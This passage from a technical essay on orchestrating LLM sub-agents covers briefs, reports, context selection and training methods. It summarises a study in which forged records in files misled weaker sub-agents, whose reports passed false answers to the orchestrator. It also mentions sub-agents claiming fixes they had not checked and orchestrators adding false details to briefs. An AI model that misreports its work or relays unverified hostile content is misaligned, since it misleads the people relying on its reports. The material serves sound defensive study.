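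A lookup tied to a particular action is more promising. When Sun and colleagues showed the executor a simulated permission record at the moment it had to act, it chose no forbidden actions, even though the handoffs were still damaged.

Permission to ask questions helps when the sub-agent notices that something is unclear. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tested agents with incomplete instructions, found that the agents asked few questions about unclear constraints and that the estimated gains in compliance were limited. A specific requirement may work better than a general permission. In the experiment on blockers, instructing agents to request human approval also reduced forbidden actions to zero.

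Sub-agents also need someone to answer their questions. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests pairs of coding agents, describes coordination breaking down when one agent doesn't answer the other's question. If the sub-agent can't reach the orchestrator while it works, the orchestrator can instruct it in the brief to stop and return the question as its report. Letting the sub-agent ask questions does little about unwritten decisions, because an agent that picks a colour or a variable name seldom realises there is anything to ask.

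## Reports back and repeated summaries

Whether a sub-agent stops with an answer or a question, the orchestrator sees only its report. The report stays in the orchestrator's history, which the orchestrator draws on to write the next brief. If a sub-agent works out why a repair fails but reports only that it fails, the orchestrator can't pass on the reason.

Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *RobotUse*, express this as a formula:

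Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ ⊕ (gᵢ, ρ(hᵢ))

Here Hᵢ is the orchestrator's history before subtask i, gᵢ is the subtask, hᵢ is the sub-agent's own history and ρ(hᵢ) is its report. The symbol ⊕ means that the system appends the subtask and the report to Hᵢ. Anything in hᵢ that ρ leaves out is missing from every later brief, unless the sub-agent saved it somewhere else.

### What a report should contain

AOrchestra's reports cover the result, any files produced and any errors. For Terminal-Bench, Ruan and colleagues use four fields:

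- **status**, which is "done" or "partial"
- **completed**, the steps that worked
- **issues**, the attempts that failed and why
- **message**, a short description of the current state

The orchestrator's next brief has to list steps to repeat and approaches to avoid, so it can take both almost directly from this report.

The separate model that summarises each run also compares the run with the original task and lists, in five to ten points, what the sub-agent completed and what remains. This may be how the finding about the snake's sleeves was preserved, since the sub-agent that made the finding ran out of time.

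RobotUse controls a robot arm. The orchestrator describes a subtask in words, such as grasping a cup. The sub-agent chooses points and gripper positions on camera images, and ordinary software computes the motion. The sub-agent's report gives the outcome and the reason for it, the current image, the choices that mattered, any revisions and any unresolved issues. The image lets the orchestrator check the scene without relying on the sub-agent's description.

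Lee and colleagues compared this arrangement with a single agent that used the same model and tools but did all the work in one conversation. Each ran 120 times on simulated tasks.

| Measure | With sub-agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 54 of 120 | 49 of 120 |
| Model calls per task | 41.6 | 41.1 |
| Average input per call, tokens | 13,070 | 55,010 |
| Total tokens per task | 597,000 | 2,909,000 |
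| Cost per task | $0.51 | $1.22 |

The five-task lead could be due to chance, but the saving is large. Both systems made about the same number of calls, so the saving came from shorter inputs. The reports evidently held enough information for the orchestrator to continue, though the experiment didn't test which fields the orchestrator needed.

RobotUse also uses its reports to improve its written guidance, which a model revises between rounds of tasks after reading only the orchestrator's record. In some cases, an agent had assumed that it had turned an object because the gripper had closed, so one revision added an instruction to confirm the turn by looking. Coding sub-agents can make the same mistake by reporting that an edit fixed a bug when they have only made the edit.

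For the login bug, a useful report could look like this, with invented details:

```text
Status: done.
Cause: src/lib/tokens.ts, line 48, deletes the old token before
the new one is saved.
Evidence: all three failing tests send a request in that gap. With the
renewal switched off, all three pass.
Ruled out: the token's lifetime in src/api/auth.ts.
Not checked: whether the old login page calls the same function.
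Could not open or run: nothing.
```

The line about the old login page matters most for the next brief, because whoever repairs line 48 has to check that page first. The last line is for failures that sub-agents may otherwise leave out, such as a website that blocked them.

### Eight lives in a world with hidden rules

Information in a good report can still be lost if later summaries replace the report. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much a chain of agents loses this way. On real tasks, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed to understand something or understood it and didn't write it down, so Liu built 56 small text worlds in which the right answer is known.

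Each world is a program with hidden rules. An agent reads a screen of text, replies with up to five actions and sees the result. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation, and the second completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move in between. If the agent takes too long, the life ends. The screen doesn't show these rules or the goal. Five marks show how far the agent has come, so each life scores from 0 to 5.

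The rules of each world fit into a note of at most 300 characters, or about 75 tokens. The model that Liu used to check the worlds reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with such a note from the designer and in 0.6% without it. A chain that fails therefore does so because it lacks knowledge, not because the notes are too short. Successive lives use different layouts of the same world, so an agent can't succeed by copying its predecessor's route.

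Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

| Condition | What the player receives | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Its own whole history, as one agent plays every life | No note |
| Record relay | The full record of all earlier lives | No note |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the full record of every life so far |
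| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the latest life only |

In the three relays, a new agent plays each life. The records contain screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning. The next table gives average scores in lives 5 to 8. The exceptions are the two conditions without a sequence of lives, in which the agent received either nothing or the designer's note.

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Share of learning lost, % |
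|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39 |

The last column divides the gap between Memory and Relay by what Memory gained over an agent with no information. Between 19% and 48% of what a model learned from its own history did not pass through the notes. After eight lives, the chain was at the level a single agent reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives.

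### Which step loses the information

Neighbouring rows in the table of conditions differ in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

Memory − Relay = (Memory − Record relay) + (Record relay − Compaction relay) + (Compaction relay − Relay)

The first part is the loss from changing the agent, the second from compressing the record once, and the third from compressing it repeatedly. Liu measured all three for three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where it had lost the most. The table gives the losses in marks.

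| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A new agent with the full record did about as well as the agent that had played all the earlier lives, and with Astra it did slightly better. So a record of actions and results was enough for a new agent to match the earlier one, even without the reasoning behind them.

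Repeated compression caused the largest share of the loss for the two stronger models, Astra and Sol. Notes of the same length written from the full record recovered 82% of Astra's loss and 70% of Sol's, but only 40% of Terra's. For Terra, a single compression caused slightly more loss than the repetition did. A weaker model apparently benefits less from a full record.

These percentages probably overstate the typical benefit, because choosing the worlds with the largest measured losses also selects chains that happened to go badly. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that Sol had lost, or about 61%. Astra recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks it had lost on the 29 worlds where Liu tested it.

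The loss also depended on how hard the world was. Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds it could solve within two lives, but 1.01 marks in worlds that took it more than four lives or that it never solved. An agent that can work out the rules in one life only has to state them in its note. When working them out takes several lives, the early agents leave clues they can't interpret out of their notes, so a later agent has nothing to compare its own observations with.

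The notes support this explanation. Liu had a model check each note against a list of its world's rules. In Sol's ordinary chain, a rule that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. On 12 worlds, including the ten with the largest losses, Sol's late notes stated 24% of the rules correctly in the ordinary chain and 47% when the writer had the record.

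**Better instructions did not work as well as letting the writer read the record.** On its ten worst worlds, Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes and 3.47 when the writer could read the record. It scored 1.98 when the writer was asked to revise the old note, and 1.57 with a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Marking claims as verified still helps a reader who can check the unverified ones, but it can't restore an observation that nobody passed on.

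Ordinary notes did better with more space, scoring 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. Doubling the limit again brought no further gain, and the chain still scored about half a mark below the single agent.

### How closely this resembles delegation

Hidden-rule worlds are an extreme case, and Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size occur in software work. A coding agent can reread files and repeat tests, while an agent in these worlds can't return to an earlier life. The reports Anthropic describes are also much longer than any notes Liu tested, at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 characters.

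An orchestrator also normally keeps every report, whereas each agent in the chain receives only the latest note. A finding passed between sub-agents through an orchestrator is therefore summarised twice, once in the report and once in the receiving sub-agent's brief, however many other sub-agents have worked in between. The chain is more like a long session that repeatedly summarises its own history to free space, or an orchestrator that writes each brief by editing the last one.

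Ordinary delegation is most like the experiment when no single sub-agent sees enough to explain a problem. Suppose the login test fails only now and then. Three sub-agents investigate in turn, each sees one failure, and each reports that it could not find the cause. All three failures came within a second of a token renewal. The timing is in their logs but not in their reports, so an orchestrator that kept the logs could still find the pattern.

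### Keeping the record

The practical rule is to keep the raw record and write each new summary from it, never from the previous summary. The record can sit in a file, where it takes up storage but no space in the context window.

Other work supports parts of this rule. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out that whoever writes a summary doesn't know what will be asked later, and that the answers often depend on exact values, units or rejected options. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that if a system discards the originals, errors grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary also affects the next. If the system keeps the originals and can search them, the predicted error stays flat.

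Repeated rewriting can also drop a fact that the model had no reason to remove. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks a user's favourite skincare brand through a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session. The brand was at word 136 of 340 after session 8 and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. The next five versions were too long, so the program cut 159 to 630 words from the end of each, and the brand disappeared.

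*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory system built on this rule. The system adds to its records of lessons and events but never edits them, and it rebuilds everything else from the record of the work whenever the format changes. The author has no evidence that this system outperforms one that keeps rewriting its memory, so Liu's experiment remains the best direct support for the rule.

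Reading the whole record each time costs more than reading only the newest part. Suppose eight sub-agents work in turn and each leaves a record of 30,000 tokens. Reading only the newest record after each run takes 240,000 tokens in total, while reading all the records so far takes 1,080,000. At $5 per million tokens, that is $1.20 compared with $5.40. If new records go at the end and the older ones stay in the prompt cache, at a tenth of the normal price, the $5.40 falls to $1.62.

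By the eighth summary, the writer has 240,000 tokens to read and may itself overlook things. On long jobs, the orchestrator can instead keep all the reports in its context and open the records when reports conflict or several attempts fail without explanation. The decision to open them can't depend only on the model noticing a gap. Task scores did not improve when Salle and colleagues only told agents where their saved history was, whereas Liu gave the writer the record itself.

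### When a weaker model does the reading

Developers often use a cheaper model for sub-agents that read large amounts of text. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested what happens when some of that text is false. Agents had to answer questions from files that contained both the true record and a forged one, which a careful reader could tell apart.

In one test, Claude Opus 5 read files containing a forgery in Claude Code and accepted the false answer once in 180 tries. When the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported back, Opus accepted it 75 times. It never did when the sub-agent was another Opus 5. Codex showed the same pattern with a different forgery, and delegation produced no such errors when the files contained no forgery. Most of the errors therefore came from the weaker reader rather than from delegation alone.

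Opus noticed the sign of forgery every time it opened the file, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator still gave the false answer in 21 of those 96, so a warning in a report was less effective than seeing the source. Some other forgeries fooled both models, and using a sub-agent often made little difference with those.

In a separate simulation, five strong models received a report from a worker that an attacker had tried to mislead. They repeated the worker's error in 95% to 98% of cases, but none did when they also received the original source. In a coding product, requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40. A plain warning that the files might be unreliable worked about as well, with 1 error in 40.

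This result bears on the choice of model for each sub-agent. A cheap model is reasonable for finding files or running tests, where the orchestrator can easily check the result. If the subtask is to judge which source to believe, the sub-agent should be as capable as the orchestrator, or the report should include the passages so that the orchestrator can judge them itself. Using equally strong models doesn't make delegation safe in general, though. Stojanovska and colleagues used the same model on both sides and still found that orchestrators added false details to their requests.

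### Resuming an earlier sub-agent

A report matters less if the sub-agent that wrote it can continue working. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested this on 423 tasks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The model had to write a program and prove that it met its specification. Each system could make up to 50 model calls per task.

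In the first design, the orchestrator ran several sub-agents for up to five turns each and received a short report from each. This design solved 67.8% of the tasks with GPT-5.4. The sub-agents spent most of their effort searching the mathematical library, often for results that earlier sub-agents had found. Yao then let the orchestrator resume earlier sub-agents, and the solved rate fell to 66.4%, a difference of six tasks. The resumed sub-agents searched even more. Yao suspects they went back to the library because their new instructions named results from other sub-agents' reports.

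The second design worked better. It ran one sub-agent at a time for up to ten turns and let the orchestrator read the sub-agent's full transcript. When the first attempt failed, the orchestrator either resumed that sub-agent or started a new one. At first, new sub-agents began with an empty context, but in the final version they usually inherited an earlier sub-agent's context. The table shows what happened in the second round.

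| Second sub-agent | Cases | Solved, % | Library searches | Proofs submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, empty context | 95 | 17.9 | 15.1 | 1.9 |
| Resumed | 62 | 38.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| New, usually with inherited context (final version) | 100 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Resumed (final version) | 70 | 48.6 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Resumed sub-agents succeeded more than twice as often, but the orchestrator chose which ones to resume and probably favoured those close to a proof. The drop in searching is more convincing evidence that the old context was useful. In the second round, inherited context more than halved the searches of new sub-agents but did not raise their success rate.

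Overall, the second design solved 81.8% of the tasks, and the final version 88.2%. A single agent with the same budget solved 95.0%. After 20 calls, the orchestrator had solved 35.5% of the hardest tasks and the single agent 32.3%, but the single agent had overtaken it by the 30th call. Yao attributes this to the orchestrator interrupting work that needed many small corrections in a row.

Resuming a sub-agent can also be cheaper than starting a new one. In Yao's second round, resumed sub-agents ran for about four turns and new ones for about eight. Suppose the old context holds 40,000 tokens, while a new sub-agent starts with 6,700 and has to find another 20,000 that the old one already had. At the same cache prices as before, four resumed turns cost the equivalent of 16,000 full-price tokens, and eight new turns cost about 45,000. If the cache has expired after a long pause, resuming costs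 52,000, which is more than starting again.

### Keeping one search agent for the whole task

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, take the idea further. Their Librarian is a search sub-agent that stays available throughout a coding task and remembers its earlier searches. It differs from an ordinary search sub-agent in four ways:

- It keeps one session for the whole task.
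- It answers with file names and line numbers, and a program inserts the text for the orchestrator.
- It only looks things up, and leaves diagnosis and editing to other agents.
- Before each search, it receives a list of the lines that have changed since the last one.

The researchers added the Librarian to two existing multi-agent systems, HyperAgent and BOAD, and ran each with two Qwen3.6 models on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPU energy use fell by 11% to 25%, while the share of tasks solved stayed the same or rose by up to 2.2 points. On 100 newer tasks, energy use fell by about 30%, and the share solved fell by two points in one system and rose by two in the other.

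Most of the energy saving came from features other than the long memory. The researchers removed one feature at a time on 100 tasks and measured the extra energy used per task.

| Feature removed | Extra energy in HyperAgent, kJ | Extra energy in BOAD, kJ |
|---|---|---|
| Single lasting session | 20.2 | 3.3 |
| Answers as file names and line numbers | 62.4 | 11.5 |
| Restriction to lookups | 37.7 | 13.9 |
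| List of changed lines | 23.5 | 5.1 |

Short answers saved so much energy because writing a token took 30 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading one in these tests. A developer can get that saving without keeping a sub-agent running, by having it return the locations of the text and using a program to fetch it.

The lasting session also helped a different kind of sub-agent, HyperAgent's test-running agent. When it kept its history, energy use per task fell from 147 to 127 kJ, and the number of solved tasks changed by only two in 100. But when every agent kept only its last five tool results, energy use rose in all four set-ups and the solved rate fell by 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points, as the agents had to look things up again.

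The Librarian reduces the energy that multi-agent systems use, but they still use more than a single agent. With Qwen3.6-27B, a single agent used 57 kJ per task, compared with 72 kJ for BOAD and 91 kJ for HyperAgent, both with the Librarian.

### Choosing between an old sub-agent and a new one

An old sub-agent is most useful when the next question is about material it has already read, such as a follow-up about session timeouts in the login session. If the orchestrator has edited `tokens.ts` in the meantime, it should list the changed lines in its new message, as in the Librarian's list. Otherwise the sub-agent may answer from the old version.

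A new sub-agent is better than a resumed one when the old context is part of the problem. Yao suggests that an agent can become attached to its first strategy, and Lyu and colleagues saw a resumed agent spend an hour on one open item in its notes. A resumed sub-agent also keeps any hostile text it has read. To get a second opinion on the cause of the login bug, the orchestrator should therefore start a new sub-agent and give it the test results without the first sub-agent's diagnosis.

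## Testing whether the selection works, and improving it

The two direct comparisons of contexts gave different results. AOrchestra's selected context came out ahead by four tasks out of 50, while agents that took over unfinished code did best with the full log. Developers using other models and tasks can't know in advance which result will apply to them, but they can run the same comparison on a sample of their own work.

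### Comparing three contexts on the same tasks

The test gives a sub-agent the instruction alone, with the full history, or with a selection, and keeps everything else the same.

1. **Save real delegation points.** When the orchestrator delegates, a program saves the history, the files and the subtask, so that all three contexts can start from the same state. In complete runs they drift apart, because each report changes the next brief.
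2. **Write the instruction once** and use it word for word in all three conditions. Otherwise an orchestrator that sends no context may put the missing facts into the instruction.
3. **Fix the model, the tools, the system prompt and the step limit,** and restore the files before each run.
4. **Run every saved point with all three contexts,** in random order, because websites and model services change over time.
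5. **Score the results without knowing which context produced them.**

A context that wins on single subtasks should then go through some complete tasks, where its effect on later briefs also counts.

It is easy to change several things at once and then be unable to tell which one helped. *SearchSwarm* reports that on 200 hard web questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without delegation, 50.0% with a delegation tool described only by its parameters, and 57.7% with a full set of instructions. Those instructions required the orchestrator to give background in every brief, but they also encouraged it to delegate more and made sub-agents cite their sources. We can't tell from these scores how much of the 7.7-point gain over the bare tool came from the briefs.

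A fourth condition, in which the orchestrator does the subtask itself, tests whether it should have delegated at all. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an ideal delegation plan for each of 166 office and research tasks, 77 of which need no sub-agents. It counts needless and missed delegation, and compares the sub-agents a system launches against those in the plan. If the plan has four sub-agents and the system launches six, three of which match, precision is 3/6, recall is 3/4 and the combined score (F1) is 0.6. Most open models did better with sub-agents than alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse and cost more with them. The plans favour parallel work by design, and the score doesn't cover what the orchestrator writes in its briefs.

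### What to record

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Success | Does the result pass the subtask's own test? |
| Total tokens | Add up what the orchestrator uses to write the brief and read the report, and everything the sub-agent uses, at their different prices |
| Rediscovery | Count turns that repeat a search, file read or test whose result is already in the saved history and still current |
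| Broken requirements | Check each of the user's requirements separately, including those that the tests don't cover |

A program can find most rediscovery of known facts by comparing the sub-agent's tool calls with those in the history. It will miss facts the sub-agent finds again through a different search, so someone should also read a sample of the runs. Some repeated calls are useful, such as rerunning a test to check a claim in the brief.

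The cost figures should include failed runs. Ding and colleagues compare costs only on tasks the system solved, which suits their purpose, but that measure would miss the expense of a context that leads to long failures.

When sub-agents run in parallel, the total number of steps says little about the waiting time. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, count the steps on the longest path instead:

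C = N + Σ max(n₁, n₂, …)

N is the number of steps the orchestrator takes, and the sum adds the longest sub-agent run from each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes 10 steps and three parallel sub-agents take 5, 8 and 20, they take 43 steps in total, but the longest path is 30 steps. A better brief for the 8-step sub-agent would save tokens but not time, because the 20-step sub-agent would still be running.

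Task success alone is too coarse a measure because a sub-agent can make up for a poor brief by rediscovering what it needs. The orchestrator can also succeed despite poor reports. In the best system that Wu and colleagues trained, 73.5% of the final answers were right, but a judge model rated only 31.5% of the sub-agents' reports as helpful and rated 9.9% as harmful.

### Scoring a brief directly

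A developer can also score the brief before any sub-agent runs. The first step is to list the facts and requirements the subtask needs, using the full history and, if possible, a successful run. The orchestrator that wrote the brief shouldn't make this list, because it would probably leave out the same things again.

The next step is to check whether each item is in the brief and whether it has kept its force. A requirement keeps its force if the brief still states it as a demand or a prohibition. A fact keeps its force if the brief states it definitely enough to act on and doesn't present it as more or less certain than it is. The table scores an invented brief for the login repair.

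| Needed item | Text in the brief | Present | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old login page has to keep working | "Some people may still use the old page." | Yes | No |
| A longer token lifetime broke the old page | "Token lifetime: tried, broke the old page." | Yes | Yes |
| `tokens.ts`, line 48, deletes the old token too early | "The fault may be in the token code." | Partly | No |
| Another agent is editing `middleware.ts` | Nothing | No | No |

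Averaging these marks would be misleading, because a single requirement that the brief doesn't make binding can ruin the result even if everything else is in order. A brief with any such requirement should fail the check.

A model can do most of the grading. Sun and colleagues had five judge models assess handoffs. On whether a blocker still worked as a blocker, pairs of judges agreed 95% of the time, and the majority verdict matched the automatic checker in 93% of cases. On whether the handoff named who could resolve the blocker, the judges agreed with each other 93% of the time but with the checker only 65% of the time. Before relying on a checker, a developer should compare its grades with a person's on a few dozen briefs, one field at a time.

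The last step is to remove one item at a time and run the sub-agent again. If success falls, the item matters. If success stays the same but rediscovery rises, the sub-agent can find the item itself, and the developer can compare the cost of looking it up with the cost of including it. If nothing changes, the item may be unnecessary, but there are three other explanations to rule out:

- The brief mentions the item elsewhere. Sun and colleagues left one field at a time out of their repairs, but the original handoffs sometimes still contained it. After they left out the owner, a text search found all four fields in 56% of the handoffs anyway.
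- Another item gives the same information. Removing both together would show this.
- The requirement never came into play. Removing the line about the old login page has no effect unless the sub-agent is tempted by a repair that would break it, so the test needs at least one such case.

The same method works for tools. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) withdrew tools at random while sub-agents were working. The sub-agents could pause and ask the orchestrator for changes, and they recovered in 92% of cases after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

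### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the full history really leads to success on 84% of tasks and the selection on 92%, the recalculated scores from AOrchestra. With separate random sets of tasks for the two contexts, the number needed in each set is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). With p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.92, n is about 255, but AOrchestra's comparison had 50.

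Running the same tasks with both contexts can reduce this number, because only tasks that one context solves and the other fails help distinguish them. The reduction depends on how many such tasks there are. All four rows below have the same eight-point difference.

| Solved only with the selection, % | Solved only with the full history, % | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 96 |
| 10 | 2 | 145 |
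| 12 | 4 | 194 |
| 14.7 | 6.7 | 260 |

In the last row, success with one context is unrelated to success with the other, so pairing no longer helps. Real tasks usually fall above that row, since a hard task tends to be hard with either context.

Testing all three pairs of contexts creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three corrects for this but raises the sample size needed with independent sets from 255 to about 340. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids this increase.

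A developer who mainly wants to save money needs to know whether the selection makes results worse. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't rule that out. If the true success rate is 84% with both the selected context and the full history, ruling out a five-point loss takes a separate set of about 665 tasks for each context, using a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

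**A 20-task pilot can catch large problems.** If runs with a brief break a requirement 10% of the time, the pilot has an 88% chance of showing this at least once. It also shows whether the scoring works, what typical failures look like and roughly how many tokens each context uses. The paired results give a first guess at which row of the table applies.

A 20-task pilot can't reliably show which context is better when their success rates differ by only a few points. Seventeen successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, one context has to win at least six tasks and lose none, or have an equally clear lead. With the rates in the table's second row, that would happen in about one of 100 pilots, and in 23 of 100 the better context would tie or lose. Zero broken requirements in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate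 of up to about 14%.

Running each of the 20 tasks five times gives 100 results from only 20 tasks. The repeats show how much the outcome varies from run to run, but they don't make the sample of tasks more representative. The analysis should therefore treat each task with all its repeats as one unit.

### Training on examples and revising the prompt

A test can also measure attempts to improve the orchestrator. Ruan and colleagues tried two methods. In the first, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,000 recorded runs, which raised its GAIA score from 56.97% to 68.48% (from 94 to 113 of 165 tasks). This training makes the small model more likely to choose the same action as the recorded orchestrator in the same situation.

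The average cost rose from $0.36 to $0.68 per task, so each solved task cost $0.99 instead of $0.63. The 56% rise in attempts might explain the gain even if the briefs did not improve. A direct test would have both versions write briefs for the same saved subtasks and give those briefs to identical sub-agents.

Feng and colleagues trained a different small model, Qwen3.5-9B, as AOrchestra's orchestrator. Fine-tuning on examples raised its GAIA score from 63.0% to 70.1%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one model, though its cause is still unclear.

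In *SearchSwarm*, fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on successful delegated research apparently improved its own research as well as its delegation. The untrained model never called the delegation tool, even with the full instructions. Fine-tuning raised its BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 68.1%. With the delegation tool removed, the trained model still scored 52.0% on 200 of the questions, compared with 43.5% for the original.

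Ruan and colleagues' second method changes only the orchestrator's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of earlier runs, with their results and costs, and suggested edits. The process took five rounds of six runs each, and the prompt with the best balance of accuracy and cost went into the next round. The score rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, and the cost per task fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

The gain in accuracy is only five tasks, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 3,300 tasks per set. The orchestrator could also choose among several models for its sub-agents, and the prompt edits were meant to make it choose more economically, so this experiment gives little evidence about context either. The method is still easy to copy, as long as the tasks used for the final test are not used to revise the prompt.

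### Training by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and a reward determines which behaviour becomes more likely, so what an orchestrator learns depends on what the reward measures.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to open a branch for a subtask and return a short summary. The basic reward R is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Three penalties, written Q, apply to parts of a run:

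- −1 for work in the main conversation once it fills more than half the context window, except turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for a branch that strays from its subtask, according to a judge model
- −1 for a failed tool call

The model makes eight attempts at each task. The training signal for each part of an attempt is:

A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. If four of the eight attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Ordinary text in a successful attempt gets a signal of +1, a straying branch gets +0.6, and a failed tool call gets −1. In a failed attempt everything gets −1 because the clipped value can't go below 0, so the penalties affect only successful attempts.

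On BrowseComp-Plus, the score rose from 42.0% to 56.7% when the reward measured only success, and to 62.0% with the penalties. The difference between the last two scores is eight tasks out of 150, which could be chance. The penalties had a clearer effect on the length of the main conversation, which grew from about 12,200 to 22,300 tokens after training on success alone but shrank to 7,800 after training with the penalties. Tool calls rose from 12.9 to 19.2 per task, so extra work again explains some of the gain.

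These branches are forks, since each starts with the text of the main conversation. The model learned when to delegate, how to stay within a subtask and what to report back, but it didn't need to learn which context to select.

Several systems from 2026 add other goals to the reward. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) rewards correct answers, valid output format, parallel and varied tool calls, and efficiency. *E³-Orch* (2026) rewards task performance, low cost, and plans that are complete enough to carry out. An orchestrator can score well on all of these and still write incomplete briefs if its sub-agents can fill the gaps.

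**Assigning credit to sub-agents.** Wu and colleagues base the reward only on whether the final answer is correct, but they don't give every agent the same reward. If they did, a sub-agent that wrote a misleading report would be rewarded whenever the orchestrator succeeded despite it. During training, a judge model that is given the correct answer labels each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Sub-agents with helpful reports aren't penalized when the final answer is wrong, and those with harmful reports aren't rewarded when it is right. The table compares four versions on BrowseComp.

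| Training | Accuracy, % | Harmful reports, % | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.50 | 12.9 | 403 |
| Then rewards for the orchestrator only | 70.39 | 11.2 | 422 |
| Then the same signal for all agents | 71.00 | 13.8 | 323 |
| Then credit according to each report | 73.49 | 9.9 | 244 |

Two of the three versions trained with rewards scored lower than before training. The best one gained one percentage point, about 13 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which could easily be due to chance. The 39% drop in steps is a more substantial improvement, especially as the reward doesn't measure speed. The judge is given both the brief and the report but grades the report. The orchestrator is rewarded only for the final answer, so a good brief gets no reward if the task fails for another reason.

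**Learning from requests.** Feng and colleagues come closest to rewarding the brief itself. Their sub-agents can pause to ask for a different goal, more context, other tools or more steps. During training, the orchestrator's own model judges whether its earlier decision caused the problem. The orchestrator is held responsible for an unclear goal, but not for a user's change of mind. If the decision was at fault, the model writes a correction, and training moves the orchestrator towards what it would have done if it had seen that correction.

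With this feedback and a reward for success, Qwen3.5-9B went from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA. With the reward alone, it reached 76.1%, or about three fewer tasks. On GAIA2, where circumstances change during the task, it scored 49.2% with the feedback and 46.1% without it. The method can't learn from a gap the sub-agent never notices. Developers who don't train models can still log such requests, since each one may point to something missing from a brief.

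A more direct reward would measure how the result changes when a particular sentence is removed from the brief, as the removal test does. Such methods were rare in the spring of 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 works up to early May. Only two assigned credit to individual messages, and only one estimated what would have happened with a different message.

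Training an orchestrator or replacing its model can change which option is best, so the comparison is worth repeating after each change. Lyu and colleagues give an example from atlas, a task in which agents rebuild a tool for managing database structures. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone and two points more with sub-agents.
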